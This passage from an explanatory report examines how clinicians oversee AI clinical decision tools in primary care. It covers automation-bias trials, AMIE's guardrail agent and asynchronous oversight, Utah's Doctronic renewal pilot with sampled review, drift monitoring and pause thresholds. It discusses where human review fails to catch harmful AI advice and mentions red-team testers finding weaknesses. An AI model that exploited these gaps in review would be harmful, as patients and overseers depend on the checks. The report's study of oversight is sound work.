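Three physicians established each patient's final diagnosis from the records eight weeks later. AMIE's list included it, or something very close, in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Other physicians compared AMIE's management plans with the clinicians', without being told which was which. They found no clear difference in safety or appropriateness but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript. Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's plans, so the plans did not affect care.

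The study had no comparison group. It excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients.

### What zero events can rule out

Seeing no safety stops in 98 patients doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n patients is (1 - p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero events is the one that makes this chance 5%:

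(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three, and for 98 patients it gives an upper limit of 3/98, or about 3%. If the true rate were 3%, a study of 98 patients would still have no events about one time in 20. A clinic that held 10,000 such conversations a year could then expect up to 300 safety stops. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

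The rule allows only for chance, and it holds only if future patients resemble those in the study and supervisors recognise every event. For example, Penda's quality team audited 100 cases from the first version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could rate, which gives an upper limit of about 3%. The later review found harmful advice in 7.8% of records. At that rate, the chance of the audit finding no cases among 99 would have been less than one in 1,000. The results probably differed because the two groups of reviewers had different standards for harm, or because the tool or the mix of cases had changed.

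### Little safety evidence from other clinics

The review by Naye and colleagues shows that researchers have rarely measured the safety of AI decision support in primary care. It includes 11 studies of many kinds of tools, but none of the Penda research, because its search ended in June 2025. Only two of the studies specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it.

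One of the two covered a remote programme for chronic muscle and joint pain, and the other covered a tool for treating depression. The depression study found no serious adverse events related to the tool, but it included only 14 patients. The exact version of the calculation above gives an upper limit of about 19% for the rate of these events.

The reviewed tools did best at narrow tasks with an obvious next step, such as flagging an abnormal heart tracing so that the doctor could order a scan. Patients' health rarely improved. All four randomised trials had a high risk of bias, and the other studies had a serious or critical risk. A few tools followed patients for months. In one trial, clinicians received a report every three months on each child's risk of an asthma attack. After a year, the reports had reduced clinicians' workload, but the children's asthma was no better controlled.

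### Months of decisions remain untested

Neither the Penda studies nor AMIE's Boston study tested a sequence of AI-guided decisions over months. AI Consult checked several decisions within a visit, but the researchers did not track how its advice at one visit affected the next. The 2025 study excluded visits to Penda's long-term blood pressure programme. The trial excluded planned and non-urgent visits, and only 1.5% of its patients were over 55. In Boston, AMIE had one conversation with each patient and no access to the medical record.

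If Mrs Pryce had been in the Kenyan trial, her follow-up would have ended 14 days after the January visit, about when her first kidney test on ramipril was due. The researchers would not have seen whether anyone read the result, what happened after the April prescription, or whether anyone asked about ibuprofen in August.

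## Why a clinician's check can fail

Most of the systems described so far rely on a clinician to stop bad advice before it affects a patient. That clinician works like a detector with two possible errors, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice. The share of recommendations that are harmful and still reach a patient is

h(1 - d)

where h is how often the software gives harmful advice and d is the chance that the clinician catches it. In the review of Penda's early records, d was only about 42%.

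Better software lowers h, but d may fall at the same time. This table uses invented figures for a clinician who checks 120 recommendations a day.

| Harmful advice (h) | Chance of catching it (d) | Harmful recommendations a day | Share that reaches patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 12 | 2.0% |
| 2% | 80% | 2.4 | 0.4% |
| 2% | 20% | 2.4 | 1.6% |

A clinician who reads carefully will regularly find errors when there are 12 harmful recommendations a day, but when there are only two or three, nearly every check ends in approval and the clinician may start to skim. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. In the third row, the software makes a fifth as many errors, yet almost as much harm gets through as before. The harm that gets through can't exceed the harm the software produces, so if h fell below 2%, patients would be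 better off than in the first row even if the clinician caught nothing. None of the studies below tested directly whether d falls as h falls.

### Both errors in one experiment

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both errors. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from a tool built on the language model Llama-4 Scout and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

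The physicians still got 128 of 736 answers wrong. The published counts imply that the tool had been right in 67 of those cases and wrong in 61, so rejecting good advice led to about as many errors as accepting bad advice. A physician who accepted every answer would have scored about 87.5%, but this approach works only while the tool is more accurate than the physician.

The physicians also judged whether the citations supported the tool's answer, and this strongly predicted what they did next.

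| | At least one citation seemed to support the answer | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, physician wrong at first: physician took the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Tool wrong, physician right at first: physician kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Citations helped physicians accept good advice, but physicians also usually accepted a wrong answer when its citation seemed to fit. The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The study also had no randomised comparison group, so some of the overall gain may have come from physicians looking at each question twice.

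### Trials with wrong advice

The best randomised evidence on automation bias comes from a trial in Pakistan. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the advice unchanged. The other half received advice to which the researchers had deliberately added errors in three of the six cases.

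| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | -14.0 (-19.7 to -8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | -18.3 (-26.6 to -10.0) |

These averages include the three cases that the researchers did not alter. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points.

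Both groups had AI advice, so the trial does not show that flawed advice is worse than none. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a notice for a research talk, wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial also can't show whether training helps, because every participant had received it.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong advice. Sánchez's review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, a far higher error rate than that of real mammography software. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

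Two simulations are closer to primary care. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes one of them, a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts, more than a fifth, contained errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. The remaining physicians put d at roughly 25% to 35%. Frequent errors therefore do not guarantee careful checking. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

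A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a trial that allowed for this. In spring 2025, thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A tool based on GPT-4o generated diagnostic suggestions in every consultation but displayed them only in a random selection. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations with the display on and 19 of 47 with it off. After adjustment, the match rate was 17 percentage points higher with the display on (confidence interval −3 to 37), so the trial suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

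### Ignored alerts

Clinicians who see too many needless warnings stop paying attention to them. This alert fatigue leads to the opposite error, rejecting good advice. The clearest example comes from hospitals, where independent researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for life-threatening infection, on 38,455 stays. Sánchez reports that about 88% of its alerts were false, so a nurse who dismissed every alert would usually have been right. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

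Focus groups at a Texas medical centre linked this model to alarm fatigue and to lost trust in later AI tools (Ulizio, Dua and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*). Primary care physicians in Israel raised the same worry about alerts (Agur Cohen, Heymann and Levkovich, 2025, *Partners in Practice*). Both studies collected opinions and did not measure how often clinicians ignored alerts. The best measurement from primary care comes from Penda, where clinicians left many red alerts unresolved until the company sped up the software and coached them.

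### Skill after regular AI use

Clinicians who get used to AI may become worse at working without it, which would also lower d. The direct evidence is conflicting and comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen.

Sánchez describes a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Changes in the patients or the season might explain some of the fall, because the study compared two periods without randomisation.

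Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. After the AI was removed, the odds ratio for finding such a polyp, compared with before AI use, was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for experienced endoscopists and 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) for inexperienced ones. These intervals are consistent with a small loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The AI had not improved the experienced group's results while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

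Neither study provides much evidence about a family doctor's skill in taking a history or questioning an old diagnosis. Some of the Israeli physicians feared losing these skills, but nobody has yet measured such a loss in primary care.

### What a reviewer sees at visit four

All of these experiments used separate cases. In a sequence of decisions, the mistake may be in an earlier step rather than in the recommendation under review. In Mrs Pryce's prescribing cascade, for example, the doctor reviews a treatment for gout in December, but the doubtful step was the "fluid retention" entry in April.

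Repeated reviews give less protection than they seem to. Suppose a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching a wrong assumption at the visit where it first appears. If each of the next three reviewers had the same chance, about 3% of these errors would remain after all four reviews. If the later reviewers each had only a 10% chance, because they took the assumption for granted, 29% would remain.

A computer error that a clinician accepts can affect later treatment. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in an old study of heart tracings accepted a computer's false reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

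Clinicians may also check the software's plan against its summary instead of the patient's record. If the summary of Mrs Pryce's notes reads "no painkillers", a plan to continue ramipril will look consistent with it, but the doctor will only have compared two outputs of the same system. To find out about the ibuprofen, the doctor would have to ask her or find a note that the summary left out.

Different clinicians review different steps, and each may assume that a colleague has already checked the earlier ones. Human approval can also make an error more persuasive. In an experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. The August doctor may trust "fluid retention" more because the nurse practitioner signed it.

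Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the screen to reject. In another small experiment in Sánchez's review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% on their own and 39% with the AI. They seem to have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

This matters because omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM. Suppose 5% of recommendations are harmful and four-fifths of those are omissions. If clinicians catch 60% of the wrong actions but only 10% of the omissions, d is 20% and 4% of all recommendations still cause harm. Catching 90% of the wrong actions would reduce that only to 3.7%.

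### Two hours of checking a day

A doctor who sees 30 patients a day and gets four recommendations for each has 120 recommendations to check. At one minute per recommendation, checking takes two hours. Thirty visits of 11 minutes, the median in the Kenyan trial, take five and a half hours, so checking would lengthen the day by more than a third.

In one minute, a doctor can compare a dose with the latest kidney result but can't reread the notes from three earlier visits. If 12 of the 120 recommendations needed five minutes each and the rest needed one, checking them all would take 2 hours 48 minutes. At 15 seconds each, the checks would take half an hour, but the doctor could do little more than read each recommendation. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, consultations with the AI display lasted only 35 seconds longer on average.

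Software may save some of this time elsewhere, but it can also produce drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patients. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that received no response.

Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 AI-supported assessments. The rate was similar with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had less time.

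### Where clinicians did better with AI

Many clinicians do better with AI than without it, even though they accept some bad advice. Sánchez reports a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is this easy to check, but this hasn't been tested. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. In primary care, a doctor can quickly check a metformin dose against kidney function, but can't quickly check whether high glucose explains Mrs Pryce's tiredness.

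Trials of language models for diagnosis have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial of 50 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although the model alone scored 92%. A later trial, registered in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), compared trained doctors with and without ChatGPT-4o, and KAUST reports a gain of 27.5 points. KAUST attributes the gain to the training, but both groups were to receive training, so the comparison measures the effect of access to the model.

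In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without. The physicians without AI could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool. AI helped most in the hardest cases, but in the easiest quarter accuracy was 7.7 points lower with it. The researchers defined difficulty by how badly physicians did without AI, which would exaggerate this pattern.

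### Designs that reduce over-reliance

Clinicians who record their own judgement before seeing the software's can compare the two, but they may still abandon their own. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians always answered first, yet they gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested AI as a first and as a second opinion in a randomised trial (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

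A warning about a particular piece of advice has stronger support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus a score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case warning together, so their separate effects are unknown.

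The traffic light depends on the other models detecting the error. If all three treat "fluid retention" in Mrs Pryce's record as correct, they could give the next prescription a green light.

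## Arranging review, escalation and monitoring

How often clinicians catch mistakes depends partly on when they review, what they can see and whether they can still stop anything. Clinics can choose from five main arrangements, and some combine them.

| Arrangement | Who sees what, and when | Power to stop | Clinician's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every decision | The treating clinician sees each recommendation during the visit | Nothing happens without approval | About two hours a day for 120 recommendations at a minute each |
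| Review before advice reaches the patient | A doctor who was not in the conversation reads the transcript, notes and draft advice afterwards | Can edit or withhold the advice | About 60% of a typed consultation in one simulation |
| Live supervision | A doctor watches the conversation, or rates each reply within minutes | Can interrupt, but the patient may already have read a bad reply | As long as the conversation, if one doctor watches one patient |
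| Review of a sample | A doctor reads a share of finished cases days or weeks later | None over those cases | 5% to 10% of the time needed to review them all |
| Action within fixed limits | A doctor sees only the cases that the software, patient or pharmacist passes on | Full power over those cases, none over the rest | Depends on how many cases reach a doctor |

Reviewing a sample takes little work, but it finds rare errors slowly. With a random 5% sample, an average of 20 harmful decisions will have been made by the time one is sampled, or ten with a 10% sample, however busy the service is. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful decisions they read, it takes twice as many on average to detect one.

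### An interview without advice

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested asynchronous oversight with a version of Google's AMIE that interviews patients and leaves all advice to a doctor. This version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google has since released newer models.

The software takes a history, asks questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, then reads a summary back to the patient and invites corrections. A separate guardrail agent checks every message for individualised medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient, and can rewrite a message up to three times. Another agent then drafts a message to the patient and writes a four-part note covering the patient's account, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and the plan.

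The overseeing doctor sees the note and draft message beside the full transcript. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, then must either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played 60 invented cases by text chat, once with AMIE and once with each of two groups of clinicians. One group was 20 early-career primary care doctors, and the other was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Like AMIE, these clinicians had to interview the patient without giving advice. Twenty primary care doctors with more experience oversaw the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and 19 others rated the results.

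| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individualised advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseeing doctor sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that the case writers had listed, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. The study's design favoured AMIE because the clinicians had no training in this unfamiliar way of working and doctors normally give advice as they go. Vedadi and colleagues, who all work for Google's parent company, say the results should not be used to rank the professions.

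The guardrail results depend on what raters count as advice. In 10% of AMIE's conversations, the rater saw possible advice, such as a suggestion to keep a more detailed blood pressure log, but no definite advice. Only one person rated each conversation. Three people had earlier rated 1,309 turns from older conversations and agreed on 80% of them.

### What the overseeing doctors added

The review step worked less well than the interview. The overseeing doctors sent 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, but the independent raters considered the final decision right in only half of cases. They thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases and that there was too little information to decide in 6.7%.

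The overseeing doctors' edits made AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 cases and better in four. Their edits improved the clinicians' diagnoses more often, in 12 cases for the early-career doctors and ten for the other group. AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and the raters may have disagreed with the overseeing doctors. Edits tended to improve AMIE's follow-up advice but worsen its choice of tests. A calculation that counts only the errors reviewers catch would leave out the good advice they make worse.

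According to an AI rater, AMIE's plans covered only 38.5% of the next steps that the case writers expected, and the clinicians' plans covered 33% to 34%.

The rate of invented or misremembered details was 12.5% for AMIE and 14% to 21% for the clinicians. In one case, AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor who read only the note would find it consistent and would need the transcript to see the mistake.

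Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text. A doctor who could complete 12 typed consultations in a session could therefore review about 20 cases. But the consultation times came from an earlier study, and people usually speak faster than they type, so an ordinary clinic might save less time. AMIE's notes were long and took slightly longer to review than the clinicians'. In interviews, the overseeing doctors said reviewing and editing took considerable effort, and that they wanted to be able to contact the patient directly.

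The study covered single consultations, so it could not show whether a doctor's correction would still be in the summary at the next visit.

### Supervision during the conversation

Vedadi and colleagues describe a faster form of supervision, which the French company Alan uses for its chatbot, Mo. Patients choose whether to use Mo, and Alan excludes high-risk conversations. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over. After the conversation, the doctor reads the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient.

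If patients can read a reply before the doctor rates it, a wrong one could go uncorrected for up to 15 minutes. That may be acceptable for a mild rash but not for chest pain, which is a good reason to exclude high-risk conversations. The 15-minute window also lets one doctor follow several conversations at once. In AMIE's Boston clinic study, Brodeur and colleagues report that each physician watched a single conversation from start to finish. Live watching and the 15-minute window both need a doctor on duty whenever patients use the chatbot. With asynchronous oversight, the doctor can review later, but the patient has to wait for advice.

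### Automatic renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is meant to move from reviewing every case to reviewing a sample. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

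The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 drugs that the software may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days. All four of Mrs Pryce's prescribed drugs are on the list. The pilot excludes controlled drugs and injections. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot also excludes pain management drugs, but the list includes ibuprofen and several similar painkillers.

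The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software compares the photo with a pharmacy database. The software then asks the patient about side effects, new illnesses, other medicines and supplements, and whether monitoring tests are up to date. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

The agreement sets three phases of review:

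1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor checks every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The 10% sample that Fierce Healthcare reports for the second phase would fall short of the agreement, which requires doctors to check every decision.

In May 2026, Utah's Department of Commerce released results from the first five months, according to TechTarget. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. One or the other approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

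The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because only cases that the first doctor questioned got a second opinion, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A second doctor might have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first phase has a serious incident, that result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%, by the rule of three.

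### Criticism and present status

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned about only after the agreement was in place. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, told Straight Arrow News that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then works out whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic's software asks about new symptoms, but it must interpret the answers without examining the patient.

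A more favourable commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), calls the early physician review and automatic escalation meaningful safeguards. The company argues that renewal delays harm patients by leaving them without drugs they need.

The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after its January 2026 launch. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, lists changes including removing one drug, having a third party validate Doctronic's data, and strengthening requirements on health records and continuity of care. The agreement's initial 12 months run to late October 2026, and Doctronic may request one extension of up to a year.

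Utah has approved new pilots. August AI plans to start with lower-risk drugs from a risk-graded list of about 148, and outside evaluators will assess its system, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

### When to pass a case to a clinician

Doctronic's software refers a case to a doctor when the database shows a different dose, when information conflicts, or when the case seems too complex. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

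At the rates from the first five months, the software would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and refer the other 280. The first reviewing doctor would question about 65 of the 720 recommendations and consider about 87 of the 280 referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might prevent some of the 87 referrals, but it could also approve more renewals that a doctor would question. The first-phase results would then apply to an older version of the software, so doctors would need to review the new version before the company relaxed the checks.

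Some escalation rules should not depend on the model's judgement of which cases are difficult. For example, a simple program could block the renewal of ramipril if the patient had no kidney function or potassium result from the past year. This would work even if the language model misread the notes.

Someone also has to be available to take the case. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. It sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. A practice with fewer staff could name one clinician for each session and a deputy who takes over if the first does not respond in time.

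### What a sequence needs

Suppose Mrs Pryce asks software like Doctronic's to renew her ramipril in July. The dose matches the database, her last kidney test was in April, and she reports no side effects. If she doesn't think to mention the ibuprofen she is taking, the renewal looks routine and a reviewing doctor would probably approve it, even though the combination is damaging her kidneys.

Access to her medical record would help only if the record contained the missing fact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discusses whether to make such access a condition of the pilot. Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he would like Doctronic to order tests and analyse results as well, which would link more of its decisions.

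Oversight of a sequence needs at least five things that a check of one decision can do without.

| Requirement | Example for Mrs Pryce | How far it has been tested |
|---|---|---|
| A visible history of assumptions | "No painkillers: her own answer, January. Ramipril started on this basis" | AMIE gave overseeing doctors its reasoning and the transcript, but for one consultation only |
| A named owner for each pending result | "Kidney test due two weeks after ramipril: practice nurse. Deputy: duty doctor" | Not tested in the AMIE, Penda or Utah work |
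| Triggers for a fresh look at the diagnosis | "Still tired although glucose has improved: reconsider the cause" | Not tested over months of care |
| Expiry dates on plans | "Ramipril plan ends in October unless a new kidney result is in" | Utah limits the number of renewals between visits, but nobody has measured the effect |
| A way to correct the stored summary | "Has taken ibuprofen since June. Replaces the January answer" | Chen and colleagues tested corrections over two further decisions, in hospital and written cases |

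The history of assumptions is most useful if it links each fact to the decisions that relied on it. When the doctor in August learns about the ibuprofen, the software could list every decision based on "no painkillers", including the higher ramipril dose and any explanation already recorded for the fall in filtration. In the version of the year with the prescribing cascade, the history would show the entry "fluid retention" with its date and the words "cause not checked", next to the date her amlodipine dose went up.

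A named owner matters because several steps have to go right. If ordering a test, attending for it, reading the result and acting on it each succeed 95% of the time, all four succeed for only 81% of patients. If the owner checks a list of overdue tests and corrects 80% of the failures, the figure rises to 96%. Similarly, if the doctor decides at the December visit to wait before referring Mrs Pryce for bowel investigation, a named person must be responsible for checking her again by a set date.

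A review trigger must compare each result with the right earlier one. Suppose the software prompts a review when filtration falls by at least 20%. Mrs Pryce's fall from 63 in April to 51 in August is 19%, so the software would not prompt a review if it compared each result only with the previous one. Compared with the January result of 68, the fall is 25%. The longer comparison will also cause some false alarms, because ramipril and empagliflozin can lower filtration harmlessly. In the cascade, a rule requiring a review at the second new drug within a year would have prompted one in August, before she developed gout. The doctor doing the review should look at the symptoms, results and dates before reading the existing diagnosis, to avoid anchoring on it.

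Plans with expiry dates have to be renewed, which takes staff time. A practice with 2,000 patients on long-term treatment, each with four plans that expire yearly, would have to renew 8,000 plans a year, or 32 per working day. At two minutes each, that is more than an hour a day. The practice could reduce this by combining plans for the same patient and setting later expiry dates for stable, low-risk treatments. An expired plan should prompt a review and, where it is safe, a short supply of the drug, because suddenly stopping a blood pressure drug could do more harm than a late review.

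A correction should replace the old fact everywhere the software uses it, while the history keeps the earlier version. It should include a date and a reason, since unexplained rejections achieved little in Chen and colleagues' audit. But new unsafe problems were more common after corrections that gave a reason, so a clinician needs to check the next few recommendations after making one.

### Monitoring after launch

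Reviewing individual patients will not show whether the whole system is getting better or worse. Delayed harm is the hardest to detect. A patient whose kidneys deteriorate over a year may go to a hospital where staff don't know about the software. Utah requires Doctronic to report harm that the company becomes aware of, but the company may not learn of such a case. A health system could look for these cases by linking each recommendation to later hospital records.

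Drift occurs when changes in a system's surroundings alter its performance, even if nobody alters the software. For example, a laboratory may change how it calculates kidney filtration, or new guidelines may make old advice wrong. Staff can watch for early signs, such as a sudden rise in missing values or in recommendations to add a drug. These signs show that something has changed, but not whether patients are worse off.

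Vendor updates can suddenly change performance. A health system could keep a set of test cases and run them through the old and new versions before accepting an update. Because language models can give different answers to the same case, the health system should also run the old version twice to see how much variation is normal. Clinicians would then need to read only the cases where the advice changed in an important way. Recording the version number with every recommendation lets the health system trace a later problem to an update.

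Averages can hide harm to a small group. If 2% of recommendations are harmful, and the rate then triples to 6% for the tenth of patients who use an interpreter, the overall rate rises only to 2.4%. Monitoring therefore has to include separate results for groups such as older patients, those with several conditions and those who speak another language.

The State of Utah wants the medical board to help evaluate its long-term regulatory ideas, which include monitoring for drift, bias and adverse outcomes. The AMIE and Penda studies did not test such a monitoring programme.

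### Deciding when to switch the software off

Before anything goes wrong, a clinic should decide what would make it pause the software. A single death that the software probably caused would justify an immediate pause. For less serious harm, setting the threshold involves a trade-off. This table assumes that a large service normally has one harmful event a month and that a fault triples that rate.

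| Harmful events in a month that trigger a pause | Chance of a needless pause within a year | Average wait for a pause after the rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 1.7 months |
| 4 | 21% | 2.8 months |
| 5 | 4% | 5.4 months |

A low threshold for pausing the software is reasonable if a pause does little harm, for example because doctors can easily take over the renewals for a week. If patients would run out of drugs, needless pauses are harmful too. The clinic therefore needs enough staff who have kept up the skills to work without the software.

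Under the Utah agreement, either the state or Doctronic can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The company must measure how often doctors agree with the software, but the agreement's list of benchmarks sets no minimum rate, so officials would have to decide after seeing the results how much disagreement is too much.

### Learning from outcomes the software has changed

When warnings prevent harm, software retrained on the resulting records can underestimate the risk and stop giving them. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of hospital admission for kidney injury, and the software warns doctors about anyone whose risk is above 5%. Doctors act on the warnings, and 40 patients are admitted that year instead of 100. If the developers then retrain the software on the year's records, it estimates the risk for such patients at 4% and stops warning about them, so admissions return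 to 100.

The same records would also make the original software look inaccurate, because it predicted 100 admissions and only 40 occurred. Someone monitoring for drift could mistake this success for a fault.

Retraining a model on advice that clinicians accepted can also reinforce its mistakes. If the software suggests "fluid retention" and the nurse practitioner enters it as the diagnosis, the record looks like a correct answer by the software, even if the diagnosis is wrong. Agreement between software and clinicians may then rise each year without any improvement in diagnosis. This is a practical concern in Utah, where Doctronic's proposal includes using clinical outcomes to retrain the software.

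Developers can reduce the problem by recording what the software recommended, whether the clinician followed it, and why. Doctors who have not seen the software's suggestions could also diagnose a sample of patients afresh. Neither step shows what would have happened without the software. To find out, researchers could switch off the warnings for a random tenth of patients. In the example, those 100 patients would have ten admissions instead of four. Withholding warnings would be hard to justify for kidney injury, though it might be acceptable for exercise reminders. When an update arrives, a health system could instead introduce it in randomly chosen practices first and compare them with practices still using the old version.

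### What a small practice can do

Even a careful practice has too few patients to detect a change in the rate of rare harms. Suppose a practice averages one serious harmful event a year. Three events in one year could mean the rate has tripled, but a practice whose rate hasn't changed would still have three or more in about 8% of years. A network of 100 such practices would expect 100 events a year, and a rise to 300 would be too large to be chance.

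| Task | Small practice | Network or regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tests and appointments | Check the overdue list every week | Compare rates between practices |
| Errors that build up over time | Read a few patients' records across a whole year | Audit a larger sample with outside reviewers |
| Rare or delayed harm | Report every suspected case | Pool reports and link them to hospital records |
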